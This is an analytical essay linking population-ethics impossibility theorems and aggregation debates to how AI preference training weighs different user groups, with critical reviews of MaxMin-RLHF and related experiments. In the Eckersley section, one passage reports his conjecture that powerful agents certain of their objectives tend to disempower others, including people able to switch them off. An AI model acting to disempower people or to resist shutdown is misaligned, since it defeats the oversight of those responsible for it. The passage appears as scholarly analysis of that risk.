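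Suppose 10,000 people live at a welfare level of 0.1 whatever we do. Adding ten people at 9 gives an average of 0.11. Adding ten people at −9 and 100,000 at 0.2 gives an average of 0.19 and a larger population, so every rule that uses the average in this way ranks the second option higher. Other rules covered by the theorem may require larger groups, but the method is the same.

Sometimes only the average rule leads to the repugnant choice. In one of Spears and Budolfson's examples, ten people have a welfare of −10, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at a millionth of a unit. Adding the excellent lives gives an average of −0.5, while adding the nearly worthless ones gives about −0.01. The average rule therefore favors the nearly worthless lives, even though adding the excellent ones gives a higher total.

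Asheim and Zuber's rule, which gives the worst-off lives the most weight, fails in another way. Suppose the weights are 0.99, 0.99² and so on, and one person lives at 2,000 in either case. Adding one life at 0.2 gives a score of about 1,960, while adding ten lives at 9 gives about 1,876. Adding the ten lives reduces the weight on the best-off person's life, which lowers the score by more than the ten lives add.

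The critical-level rule does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but it also ranks some populations badly. With a critical level of 0.5, a population of ten lives at −9 and ten at 0.1 has a value of −99. A population of ten lives at 9 and a thousand at 0.2 has a value of −215. The rule ranks the first population higher, although everyone in it is worse off than everyone in the second.

Their second theorem also covers tiny benefits to people who would exist either way. Even the minimum rule then qualifies, because it can rank a slight gain for the worst-off person above any number of excellent lives.

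The main argument for the wider definition is that every real choice leaves some people unaffected. The economist Partha Dasgupta calls choices without such people "Genesis problems" and thinks they are the wrong ones to study. Spears and Budolfson also call the exclusion of unaffected people "normatively irrelevant", but a defender of the average rule would dispute that, because the rule makes the value of an added life depend on who else exists.

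Some of the examples also have little to do with trading quality for quantity. Asheim and Zuber's rule prefers one drab life to ten excellent ones, which is strange, but not because numbers outweigh quality. Spears and Budolfson reply that choosing fewer and worse lives is even more repugnant. But if every such failure counts as a Repugnant Conclusion, the finding that no rule escapes it depends partly on the definition. They accept that a wider definition includes more rules, and they stress how many it includes. Their theorems show that a rule that avoids the original version can still produce very similar results, but not that all rules fail equally often or equally badly.

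### Accepting the conclusion

Huemer argues that several independent lines of reasoning support the Repugnant Conclusion, while the case against it rests on a bare intuition. He thinks this intuition is among the best candidates for revision, because the alternatives to the conclusion have consequences he finds even harder to accept.

He also explains why the intuition might be mistaken. According to *The repugnant conclusion is not a problem for the total view*, a forum summary of his argument, he shares other defenders' doubts about how well we imagine large numbers and drab lives, and adds that we tend to ask which world we would rather live in instead of which is better. These biases are plausible, but the premises of the proof also involve huge populations and rely on intuition. We can, however, test the premises with ten people instead of a trillion.

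Anyone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion may have to accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion too, in which the better population also contains any number of people in terrible suffering. The fifth theorem in Thomas's series derives this from a form of benign addition, general versions of the conditions about priority and elitism, and Egalitarian Dominance. The proof first improves the excellent lives and adds many barely good ones. Some people then fall into suffering while others rise to excellent lives. Finally, everyone except the sufferers moves to a barely good level.

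Arrhenius notes that someone might accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject this harsher one by giving suffering more weight. A finite extra weight would not be enough if the value of good lives adds up without limit, because enough drab lives could still make up for the suffering. One would then have to deny that good lives can make up for other people's suffering at all. Knutsson observes that Arrhenius's theorems generally assume they can, and that some people disagree. They can reject General Non-Extreme Priority, but then no number of people rising from drab lives to excellent ones could justify slightly increasing one person's suffering.

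### Rejecting transitivity

Temkin argues against transitivity on the ground that different considerations may matter in different comparisons. When we compare A+ with A, the inequality in A+ seems harmless, because it arises only from extra people having lives worth living. When we compare A+ with Z, the same inequality seems to count against A+. When we compare A with Z, the loss of everything excellent stands out. If each comparison has its own standards, the verdicts need not fit into one ranking.

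Giving up transitivity lets us keep every judgment about the populations, but Temkin himself shares the worry that it may give no guidance on what to choose. John Broome holds that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than". Arrhenius also argues that, whatever "better than" means, the theorems work without transitivity as claims about what people ought to choose. They then lead to a situation in which every available action is wrong, instead of a circular ranking.

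Acyclicity, one of the weaker forms of transitivity that Parent and Benzmüller propose, rules out only circles where each outcome is strictly better than the next. It allows the circle that the strict person-affecting view produces, because A and A+ are equally good on that view. Acyclicity doesn't help with benign addition if the improved A+ is strictly better than A, because the three judgments then form a circle that it rules out.

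### Incomparable populations and gaps between lives

Parfit's idea that some populations are neither better nor worse than each other, nor exactly equal, also affects the three-premise proof. If A and A+ are incomparable in this way, the proof no longer shows that Z is better than A. But it still shows that A is not better than Z. If A were better than Z, which is better than A+, then A would be better than A+ and the two would not be incomparable. Anyone who accepts that A and A+ are incomparable and keeps the equality premise therefore has to give up the judgment that A is better than Z, which made the Repugnant Conclusion seem repugnant.

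Arrhenius concedes that his 2000 theorem fails if some populations are incomparable. But he doubts that someone who cares only about welfare has a reason to call an excellent population and a drab one incomparable. Other values, such as liberty, could provide a reason, but we can suppose that the populations are equal in those values. Arrhenius had already tried to use weaker assumptions about ordering in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (1999), and his 2011 theorem does not assume that all populations are comparable.

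A defender of incomparability then has to deny one of the theorem's conditions. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson propose a version of the critical-level rule in which adding good lives and adding bad ones can be incomparable. Their version avoids the Sadistic Conclusion but violates Weak Non-Sadism, which requires adding the good lives to be at least as good as adding the bad ones.

Defenders of the Lexical View can instead deny that a finite number of small steps leads from an excellent life to a terrible one. Suppose two numbers describe a life, one for higher goods such as deep love and one for ordinary comforts, and no amount of comfort makes up for any loss of the higher goods. Taking away comforts little by little never leads to a life without love, so reaching a terrible life requires losing a higher good at some step. That loss is not small, so Non-Elitism is no longer plausible at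 that step. Arrhenius argues that even if welfare varies continuously, we can pick out a series of levels as close together as we like. That answers the objection that there is always another level in between, but not the objection that no series of small steps can cross the gap. Defenders who raise the second objection still have to explain why so large a gap separates lives that look nearly the same.

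*Population Ethics under Risk* considers whether introducing uncertainty could avoid the impossibility theorems, since their usual conditions don't specify how to rank gambles. But a complete theory must also rank outcomes that are certain, and the theorems still apply to those.

### Dropping the requirement

In a joint statement, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*, 29 researchers hold that a theory need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion to be adequate (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). The signatories include Tännsjö, Ng, Broome, Asheim, Spears and Budolfson, who defend quite different rules.

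Their reasons also differ. According to the announcement *Avoiding the repugnant conclusion is not necessary for …*, some think the conclusion is true. Others are unsure but would not mind much if it were, or regard it as one consideration among many. A third group thinks it makes no sense. All three groups agree that population ethics matters for practical decisions and that one consideration should not dominate it. The statement is good evidence that specialists with different views reject the requirement, but it doesn't identify which rule to use instead.

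Dropping the requirement removes the contradiction from the three-premise proof. Dropping Quality Addition as well removes it from the fourth theorem. Under the fifth theorem, anyone who also wants to avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion must still reject benign addition or one of the theorem's other conditions.

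## Whether the results about populations apply to users

The formulas for total and average utility are the same whether they are applied to whole lives or to what people gain from a chatbot, so any result that depends only on those formulas also holds for users. A developer who ranks services by total satisfaction must rank a service that barely satisfies a large enough number of users above any service that satisfies a small group well. Ranking by average satisfaction can favor adding one user whom the service harms over adding many whom it slightly helps, which is the Sadistic Conclusion applied to users.

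Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that reinforcement learning has the same logic as act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good. Both use a signal, such as reward or pleasure, to find the action that will yield the most value. But a reinforcement learning system adds up rewards over time, not over people. The developer's definition of the reward determines whether it represents everyone's total, their average or one person's wishes.

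### Eckersley's argument against a single certain objective

An objective function gives every outcome a number, so it ranks all outcomes from best to worst. Arrhenius's 2000 theorem shows that any such ranking of populations violates at least one of six strong intuitions. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) concludes from impossibility theorems like this one that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective of this kind. Its examples include autonomous weapons, risk assessment in criminal justice and software that allocates doctors' time.

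He thinks learning the objective from people doesn't avoid the problem. The theorems still apply if the trained network ranks every outcome, and people's own pairwise choices contain the same conflicts. He also rejects a fixed exchange rate between total and average utility, because a rate that seems sensible at one population size may fail at another. Suppose a developer scores services by their average utility plus 0.05 times their total utility. Service A, with ten users at a utility of 9 each, scores 13.5, and service Z, with a thousand users at 0.2 each, scores 10.2. If Z doubles its users at the same 0.2 each, its score rises to 20.2 and overtakes A's.

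Eckersley would instead build uncertainty into the objective. One way is to let the objective treat some outcomes as incomparable, but he proves that leaving only one judgment uncertain is never enough. For example, suppose the judgments about three populations are that A+ is at least as good as A, Z is better than A+, and A is better than Z. If both judgments about A+ are certain, Z must rank above A by transitivity, so the objective cannot treat A and Z as incomparable. At least two of the three judgments must therefore be uncertain.

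The other way is to give each possible ranking a probability. If a proof uses a circle of n judgments, every complete ranking violates at least one of them. The probabilities of violating each judgment therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/n or higher. For the three judgments about A, A+ and Z, the best a system can do is to give a probability of one third to each of these rankings:

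| Ranking, from worst to best | Judgment it violates |
|---|---|
| A, A+, Z | A is better than Z |
| A+, Z, A | A+ is at least as good as A |
| Z, A, A+ | Z is better than A+ |

Each judgment then has a two-thirds chance of being true. The bound is correct, but it requires little uncertainty when the circle is long. In a circle of a hundred judgments, a system could be 99% sure of each one.

Deciding what an uncertain system should do is harder. If it averaged the rankings into one expected score, it would again rank every outcome, and the theorems would apply to that ranking. Eckersley suggests that the system take the action most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person. In the example, A, A+ and Z are equally likely to be best, so the system would ask a person, who faces the same conflict. Eckersley accepts that any such rule will sometimes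 violate the constraints, but prefers this to a system that always violates the same one.

One could also reject one of the six intuitions. Eckersley calls this irresponsible for now, because philosophers and the public don't agree on which one to give up. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it is political and doesn't follow from the mathematics. The 2021 joint statement on the Repugnant Conclusion weakens the argument slightly, because in it specialists with different views agreed to drop one requirement.

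In his broadest claim, he conjectures that powerful agents that are certain about their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents that are uncertain about their objectives will not, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof of either conjecture, and the exception could cover many cases, because people who can switch a system off threaten almost anything it might be trying to achieve.

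The theorems are about rankings of populations in which different people exist. A reward model that scores two responses to one prompt doesn't rank populations. A developer who compares services with different numbers of users does produce a similar-looking ranking, but the people who join a service existed before they joined.

### People who do not use a service still exist

In Parfit's version of A+, the added people do not exist in A. But 990 people who join a service already existed, and their utility from it was zero before they joined. A calculation that covers everyone should therefore include them in A with a utility of zero.

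| Rule | A, users only | A, all 1,000 people | A+ | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 90 | 90 | 139.5 | 200 |
| Average | 9 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| Minimum | 9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Critical level of 0.5 | 85 | −410 | −360.5 | −300 |

When the average includes people who aren't users, it rises from 0.09 in A to 0.14 in A+, whereas the average over users alone falls from 9 to 0.14. The users-only average falls even though nobody's welfare does, because it counts 990 people in A+ whom it leaves out of A.

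With everyone included, all four rules rank A lowest and Z highest. The total and the average give the same ranking because the number of people is fixed, and the critical-level rule agrees with them because it subtracts the same 500 from every outcome. These three rules give the same ranking whether the count includes 1,000 people or everyone on Earth, because adding people at zero brings the averages closer to zero without changing their order. The minimum rule, however, would rank A, A+ and Z equally if the count included anyone who never uses the service, because the lowest utility would then be zero in all three.

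The contradiction in the impossibility theorems also disappears if the same people exist in every outcome. Two of the five conditions in Thomas's fourth theorem, Weak Non-Sadism and Quality Addition, concern adding people and then do not apply. A developer can meet the other three together by using the total rule.

The zero point also differs from the one in Parfit's Z. A user just above zero in the thousand-user service has a product barely worth using, not a life barely worth living. Someone who gains 0.2 from a weather app may have an excellent life, and nobody thinks a world with many such apps is repugnant. Z seems terrible because its lives are drab, and that intuition gives no reason to object to a slightly useful service.

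A developer that considers itself responsible only for its users might compare services by looking only at people who use both. This comparison gives the same circular ranking of A, A+ and Z as the strict person-affecting view.

The recalculation assumes that the service does not affect non-users. Someone who never uses a chatbot may still receive spam that it wrote, which puts them below zero. Calculations that include only users miss both these harms and the gains of people who join.

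### Small benefits to many people against large benefits to a few

Moving from A to A+ harms nobody, but in a move from A to Z, each of the ten original users loses 8.8 and each of the 990 others gains 0.2, for a total loss of 88 and a total gain of 198. All the rules in the table rank Z above A, yet one may doubt that many small gains can make up for a few large losses. Spears and Budolfson treat this as another form of the Repugnant Conclusion. Philosophers more often discuss it separately, as the problem of aggregation, which arises even when our choice doesn't affect who exists.

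The best-known example comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). After an accident in a television station's transmitter room, a technician named Jones is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to free him is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match that a huge audience is watching. Scanlon thinks we should free Jones immediately, however many people are watching. On his view, contractualism, the right principles are those nobody could reasonably reject, and objections to a principle come from individuals. Each viewer can object only to missing part of a match, which is trivial compared with what Jones suffers, and no single person experiences the sum of the viewers' disappointments.

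Strictly comparing people one at a time has an unattractive consequence. We would have to save one person from death instead of a billion people from paralysis, because none of the billion would lose as much as that one person.

### Norcross's defence of summing

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that enough mild headaches are worse than one premature death. He uses a chain of comparisons. Enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on through more serious injuries, until enough mutilations are worse than one death. If "worse than" is transitive, enough headaches are worse than a death.

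To break the chain, an opponent has to find a harm that is worse than any number of slightly smaller harms. Death seems the best candidate, but that would make one death worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Norcross doubts anyone seriously believes this.

The chain must also reach death in a finite number of steps. Even if enough cases of any harm short of death are worse than one case of some greater harm, the harms might get closer and closer to death without reaching it. Norcross names some of the steps, which helps, but he leaves the reader to fill in those between a broken ankle and mutilation.

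Norcross also argues that most of us already accept trades of this kind. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would save many lives, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. Higher limits are more convenient for many people but lead to the deaths of some. He considers eight possible differences between this case and killing someone to cure headaches, and rejects them all.

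Not knowing who will die because of a higher speed limit doesn't make the deaths more acceptable. A law to execute two people picked at random would be no better than a law to execute two named people. Drivers accept the risk and benefit from the roads, but some of the victims are children, pedestrians, or people who die from air pollution.

Another difference is that the government lets people die on the roads, while curing the headaches requires a killing. Norcross replies with a case in which nobody kills. Fred is hurrying to catch a train with the only cure for a town's daily headaches when he sees a baby drowning. If he stops, he will miss the train. Most people think he must save the baby, however large the town is, so the distinction between killing and letting die can't explain their reaction.

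A higher speed limit may be a good bet for almost everyone in advance, because each driver gains some time in return for a tiny risk. But the move from A to Z is not a bet for the ten users who lose most of their benefit if the developer already knows who they are. Norcross's list doesn't quite cover this difference.

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, makes a second argument, based on risk. He says it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to face a one-in-a-million risk of death, since about five of them would die. He also says it is better for five million people to face that risk than for all of them to have a moderate headache for a day. He concludes that one death is better than five million such headaches.

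Someone who compares people one at a time will reject the claim that one certain death is better than five million tiny risks of death, because each risk is trivial by comparison. But they must then prefer an option that will probably kill about five people to one that kills one. *Aggregating harms* (Carlson, 2008) claims instead that the 1997 argument relies on a false assumption and that the analogy with speed limits is dubious.

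### Counting only claims of comparable strength

Many philosophers want a position between summing everything and comparing only individuals. They think enough cases of paralysis could outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could. Scanlon himself allows numbers to matter when the smaller harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one. Frances Kamm's Principle of Irrelevant Utilities excludes some gains and losses that are too small to consider when others have much more at stake. If we can either save one person's life or save another person's life and cure a third person's sore throat, she thinks the sore throat should not determine whom we save.

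Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this idea into a rule he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing against it. Under this rule, we should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of the claims that count, weighted by strength.

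Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, asks us to decide whether a weaker claim is strong enough to count against a stronger one by imagining that the weaker claim is ours and caring about our own interests as much as morality permits. A person may use their own resources to avoid becoming paraplegic even if a stranger then dies, so paraplegia counts against death. A headache doesn't count against death because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid one.

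Many people's judgments seem to fit this rule. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64% said that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh one death but that no number of headaches could. Another 31% said neither could, and only 4% said both could. He warns that the sample probably isn't representative even of philosophers, since people interested in the topic were more likely to respond.

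Voorhoeve also cites public outrage at a 1990 priority list for Oregon's Medicaid programme, which pays for poor people's health care. Officials ranked tooth capping above treatment for life-threatening appendicitis because capping was more cost-effective. The outrage fits Voorhoeve's rule, but it would equally fit a rule that always puts the largest individual loss first.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that public health systems routinely treat minor ailments while people die of other causes, and few people complain. Voorhoeve replies that minor ailments sometimes become serious, such as when a cold turns into a lung infection. Taxpayers may also be willing to pay more for a system that covers minor ailments, and if so, treating these ailments takes nothing from the dying.

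The answer for the move from A to Z may depend on what the numbers represent. Suppose the ten original users are tenants who need detailed legal advice to avoid eviction, and the other 990 would get slightly better jokes. The sympathy test then excludes the 990, since nobody may let a stranger lose their home for a better joke. Now suppose the ten each lose an hour of their time and the 990 each save 82 seconds. The ratio of loss to gain is the same, but adding up the minutes and favouring the 990 seems much less objectionable. This suggests that the resistance to summing depends partly on how serious the largest loss is, whereas Voorhoeve's rule depends only on relative strength.

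### Objections to limiting which claims count

Under Voorhoeve's rule, an option that we will not choose can affect what we should do. Suppose we can save either a thousand people from paraplegia or a billion people from losing a finger, and the rule favours saving the fingers. Then we learn that we could instead save one person from death. A finger may be too small a loss to count against death, in which case the rule requires us to save the thousand from paraplegia, even though the one person still dies.

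Voorhoeve compares this to a promise. Suppose you may keep your spare room to yourself, even though hosting an asylum seeker would be admirable. If you have promised the room to a friend, you may no longer keep it to yourself, but you may still break the promise to host the asylum seeker. In the same way, he thinks, respect for the dying person rules out saving fingers but not preventing paraplegia. The comparison makes the pattern less strange, but Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's defence of the circular choices his rule requires fails.

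A more damaging problem arises when a group contains people with different needs. In *On limited aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) imagines a lifeboat crew that can save either 100 people from a mild impairment or ten people from a severe one. The crew heads for the 100, because their claims count and together outweigh those of the ten. It then learns that one person among the 100 is dying. If claims count only when they are comparable with the strongest claim present, the mild impairments no longer count. The choice is now between one death and ten severe impairments, and Tomlin supposes that the ten impairments outweigh the death. The crew must then turn around and save the ten, because someone in the larger group needs help more urgently than it had thought.

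One could instead compare each claim only with the other group's claims, but Tomlin shows that this can count one person's mild impairment while ignoring a billion identical ones on the other side. Suppose ten severe impairments only just outweigh one death, and we add one mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion to the other. The single mild impairment counts because it is compared with severe impairments, but the billion do not because they are compared with a death. The one extra claim can therefore change the decision in favour of the smaller group.

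Tomlin accepted the view until he found these cases, and he now doubts that any rule for deciding which claims count can avoid both problems. Mann defends the view against him in *The relevance view*, so the dispute is not settled. But the problem matters for any service with varied users, because its user groups will nearly always include both large and small needs.

Tomlin also points out that many real decisions are not choices between whole groups. A hospital with $1 million could buy two life-saving operations at $500,000 each or a billion headache pills at a tenth of a cent each. It could also buy one operation and half a billion pills, so no two patients are strictly in competition. Computing capacity can be divided in the same way, so a service may be able to give a few people with serious needs all the help they require and still offer everyone else something, which is closer to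 A+ than to Z.

### Choices that affect who exists

Some systems may influence which people come to exist, and the theorems apply directly to those systems. Eckersley mentions software that allocates scarce medical resources and so has to trade off patients' life spans, quality of life and fertility. If it funds more fertility treatment, children will be born who otherwise would not exist. We can't treat these children like non-users of a chatbot, who exist whether or not they join. Eckersley also worries that learning an objective from the preferences of existing people may build in a person-affecting view, since future people cannot give feedback.

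### A test for comparing two outcomes

To see whether population ethics bears on a decision, a reader can ask who exists in both outcomes, what a utility of zero means, and whether anyone loses. If the same people exist in both outcomes, the comparison should include all of them. Zero should then mean being no better or worse off than without the service, so non-users whom the service doesn't affect are at zero. If somebody gains and nobody loses, the change is an improvement for the people involved, and there is no need to add up utilities. If someone loses, the decision depends on how to weigh their loss against other people's gains.

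| Decision | Who exists in both outcomes | What zero means | Who loses | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use spare capacity to admit 990 people (A to A+) | Everyone | No better or worse off than without the service | Nobody | Nothing about welfare, unless equality matters in itself |
| Take capacity from ten users to serve 990 others better (A to Z) | Everyone | No better or worse off than without the service | The ten users | Whether many small gains outweigh a few large losses |
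| Fund fertility treatment instead of other care | Everyone except the children who may be born | For the children, a life neither good nor bad | Patients who miss other care | How to value added lives, and how to weigh them against the patients' losses |

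## Controlled experiments with different aggregation rules

When the developer's choices don't affect who exists, the dispute is about how to weigh some people's losses against others' gains. Researchers have trained models under several aggregation rules and measured how each group of users fares. This requires knowing how good every response is for every user, and real chatbot users seldom provide this information. Most of the experiments therefore simulate the users, or start from people's ratings and simulate their comparisons.

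### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to train a language model by the minimum rule. The method first sorts users into groups without using information about who belongs where. The developer picks the number of groups, say two, and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each user to the reward model that gives that user's recorded choices the highest probability. It then retrains each reward model on its own users' comparisons and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This requires a record of who made which comparison.

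The method then trains one language model for everybody. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the model to raise that group's score, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Comparisons alone can't determine which group is worst off. Suppose one group's reward model scores y at 1 and z at 0, and the other's does the reverse. The minimum rule, which maximizes the lowest group average, makes the language model give each response half the time, so both groups average 0.5. But a Bradley–Terry fit determines scores only up to an added constant. If we add 1 to all of the first group's scores, its average can never be below the second group's, so the minimum rule gives z, the second group's preferred response, every time.

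### The impossibility result

Chakraborty and colleagues also present a theorem about pooled training. For a given group, they compare the pooled model with a model trained for that group alone, judging both by the group's own reward model. According to the theorem, the gap is at least

C · (sum over groups k of: share of feedback from k × distance between k's choices and this group's choices),

where C is a constant that shrinks as the KL penalty rises. With two groups that supply 80% and 20% of the feedback, this lower limit is four times as high for the minority as for the majority. That makes sense, because the pooled choice probabilities are a weighted average and lie closer to the majority's.

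With three or more groups, the formula in the paper's February 2024 version can fail because groups on opposite sides of the average can cancel out. For example, if three equally large groups choose y over z 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, the pooled rate is 50%. The pooled reward model then fits the middle group perfectly, so that group's gap is zero, but the formula gives a positive number.

"Impossibility" is also a strong word for this result. If two groups want different things, no single model, including one trained by the minimum rule, can serve both groups as well as separate models would.

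### What the minimum rule achieved

A small experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, to generate film reviews. Simulated users who preferred positive reviews supplied 80% of the comparisons, and users who preferred short reviews supplied the other 20%. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews. Training by the minimum rule produced reviews both positive and short, which was possible because the two preferences hardly conflict.

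The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the users, each instructed to hold one of two preferences, and also judged the results. For each of three such pairs of preferences, the sorting step received 60 users, 30 with each preference, and had placed all of them correctly after four rounds. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each trained model's answer beat the original Tulu2-7B's.

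| Preferences | Training | First group | Second group | Average of the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Pooled, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 | 54.0 |
| | Pooled, 10 to 1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 50.1 |
| | Minimum rule | 57.5 | 60.0 | 58.8 |
| Pair 2 | Pooled, equal groups | 53.7 | 54.0 | 53.9 |
| | Pooled, 10 to 1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 50.0 |
| | Minimum rule | 54.5 | 56.0 | 55.3 |
| Pair 3 | Pooled, equal groups | 55.9 | 52.6 | 54.2 |
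| | Pooled, 10 to 1 | 56.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 |
| | Minimum rule | 57.8 | 55.6 | 56.7 |

The paper's headline result is a gain of over 33% for minority groups, which matches the rise from 45.1% to 60.0%, or 15 percentage points, in the first pair. But that comparison changes both the aggregation rule and the mix of users. Chakraborty and colleagues describe sorting an even mix of users and report one result for the minimum rule in each pair, so the fairer baseline is pooled training on equal groups. Against that baseline, the second group gains 8, 2 and 3 points across the three pairs, and the first group gains between 1 and 2.

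The majority lost little or nothing under the minimum rule. Its win rate was 0.3 to 1.1 points below the best pooled run in each pair, and above most of the others. With only 50 test prompts, chance can easily move a win rate by 7 points, so these losses and the smaller gains are weak evidence of a real difference. More consistently, the minority did worse in all three pairs when it supplied a smaller share of the data.

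When the groups were equal, both did better under the minimum rule than under pooled training. This is odd, because if pooled training had found the model with the highest average, no other model could have been better for both. The separate reward models were probably more accurate than the pooled one, which predicted only about 69% of choices even with equal groups. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowing the groups, whatever rule is used. The study has no baseline that fits a reward model for each group and then averages them, so the effect of the minimum rule can't be isolated.

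Whether average accuracy falls depends on how the groups are weighted. As the majority-to-minority ratio goes from 1:1 to 10:1, the pooled reward model's accuracy for the minority falls from 70% to 42%, and the paper's total accuracy, which counts the two groups equally, falls from 68.6% to 56.8%. If we count users equally instead, accuracy at 10:1 is 68.9%, slightly higher than the 68.6% at 1:1, so a developer who tracked only this average would not see the minority's loss.

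### Methods that followed

Brodkey and colleagues describe several later ways to protect groups. Group Robust Preference Optimization, which Ramesh and colleagues proposed in 2024, tells the language model which group a user belongs to and trains it to lower the highest training loss among the groups. But a high loss doesn't reliably show that a group needs more training. If a group's members choose at random, their average loss can't fall below 0.69 per comparison, so training may concentrate on a group it cannot help.

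Other researchers have used rules other than the minimum. Latham and Moharrami (2026) maximise average welfare while keeping protected groups above set levels. Kim and colleagues (2026) look for a mixture of responses that represents each group in proportion to its size. Halpern and colleagues (2025) learn a collection of reward functions, without needing groups, so that the share of functions favouring one response over another matches the share of annotators who do.

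### Detecting disagreement before choosing a rule

A developer may not know whether users disagree enough for this to matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda theorem, also designed a reward model that can help the developer find out. Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score.

In one version, the range is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The predicted probability that y beats z is

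Φ((μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the means differ by 1, y wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% of the time when both are 2. A second version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. Training uses ordinary comparisons, with no information about who made them.

The artificial data from their test of the Borda theorem show how such a model can detect disagreement. A response numbered 0.8 or higher is excellent in half of all cases and worthless in the rest, so it wins about half its comparisons whether the rival is poor or fairly good. A model can produce that pattern by assigning the response a wide range of scores, but not by assigning it a single score. The trained models predicted wide ranges for these responses and narrow ones for the others.

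The test on real data used a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. Raters had been instructed to pick the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained models on each half and on both together, without giving the models the instruction each rater had followed. They then calculated r², which is the variation in average scores between responses divided by the sum of that variation and the average spread of scores within each response. An r² of 1 means that the response alone determines the score. A lower value means that something missing from the data, such as the rater's identity or instructions, also affects the score.

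| Training data | r², bell-curve version | r², fixed list of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave a lower r² for the mixed data, so the method detected the conflict between the instructions. But a single r² value is hard to interpret on its own, because 0.53 came from mixed data in the bell-curve version and from data with a single instruction in the other. A developer would have to compare r² with its value on similar data known not to be mixed.

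The conflict in this test was between two labelling instructions, a cruder division than differences in taste among users. The method also treats careless choices as a source of spread, so a low r² might reflect haste rather than disagreement. It draws the two scores in a comparison independently, so it can show that people disagree about each response, but not that the people who love one hate the other. A developer who wants to know which users a response would fail still needs to link each person's answers.

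The range can also guide training. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the low end of its range, a kind of softened minimum rule. They found that this made their reward models less likely to favour harmful answers, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary requests.

### Serving groups differently

Both methods so far give everyone the same language model. If a service has some information about its users, it can give each group its favourite response without making anyone else worse off.

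Most people belong to many groups, which makes this harder. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 possible combinations, and few services have enough data to train on each separately. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one mixture of responses for each group and give each user a weighted blend of their groups' mixtures. After each comparison, the mixtures of all the user's groups shift towards the winner, and groups whose mixtures do well in comparisons gain weight in the blend.

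They tested this on the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They converted the ratings to utilities in equal steps, from 0 for a rating of 1 to 1 for a rating of 5. They set some respondents aside for choosing the groups, which left 3,369. The groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little coffee expertise, people with children and people who work from home.

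Each training respondent supplied one simulated comparison between two coffees, in which the higher-rated coffee won and a coin flip decided ties. The learning methods received the winner and the respondent's groups but not the ratings. A KL limit kept every mixture fairly close to serving all four coffees equally often, so no coffee could make up more than about 73% of a mixture. The researchers trained on nine tenths of the respondents, measured utility on the remaining tenth, and repeated this many times.

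They report distortion for the worst-off group, with the group's own best permitted mixture as the benchmark. Lower is better.

| Method | Worst-group distortion, coffee | Worst-group distortion, chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method, one mixture for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, one mixture for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all options equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

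A distortion of 1.28 means the worst-off group got about 78% of the utility it could have had, and 1.08 means about 93%. The difference between the two methods is well outside the margin of error. Over all coffee drinkers, the groupwise method had a distortion of 0.992 and Nash learning 1.005, so average utility rose by only about 1%. A figure below 1 is possible because the benchmark gives everybody in a group the same mixture. Nearly all the benefit went to groups that had done badly under the single mixture.

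Serving the four coffees at random was better for the worst-off group of respondents than either method that learned one mixture for everyone. Those methods raised average utility across all respondents but lowered it for several subgroups. Loosening the KL limit made the Nash learning results better still for the population as a whole but worse for older people, women and novices, while the groupwise method improved.

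The chatbot column comes from a more artificial study, in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, played sixteen characters and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Two of the answers were wrong, and the untrained mixture gave a wrong answer a third of the time, which helps explain its poor result. Agreement among simulated characters is weak evidence of how real people would rate the answers.

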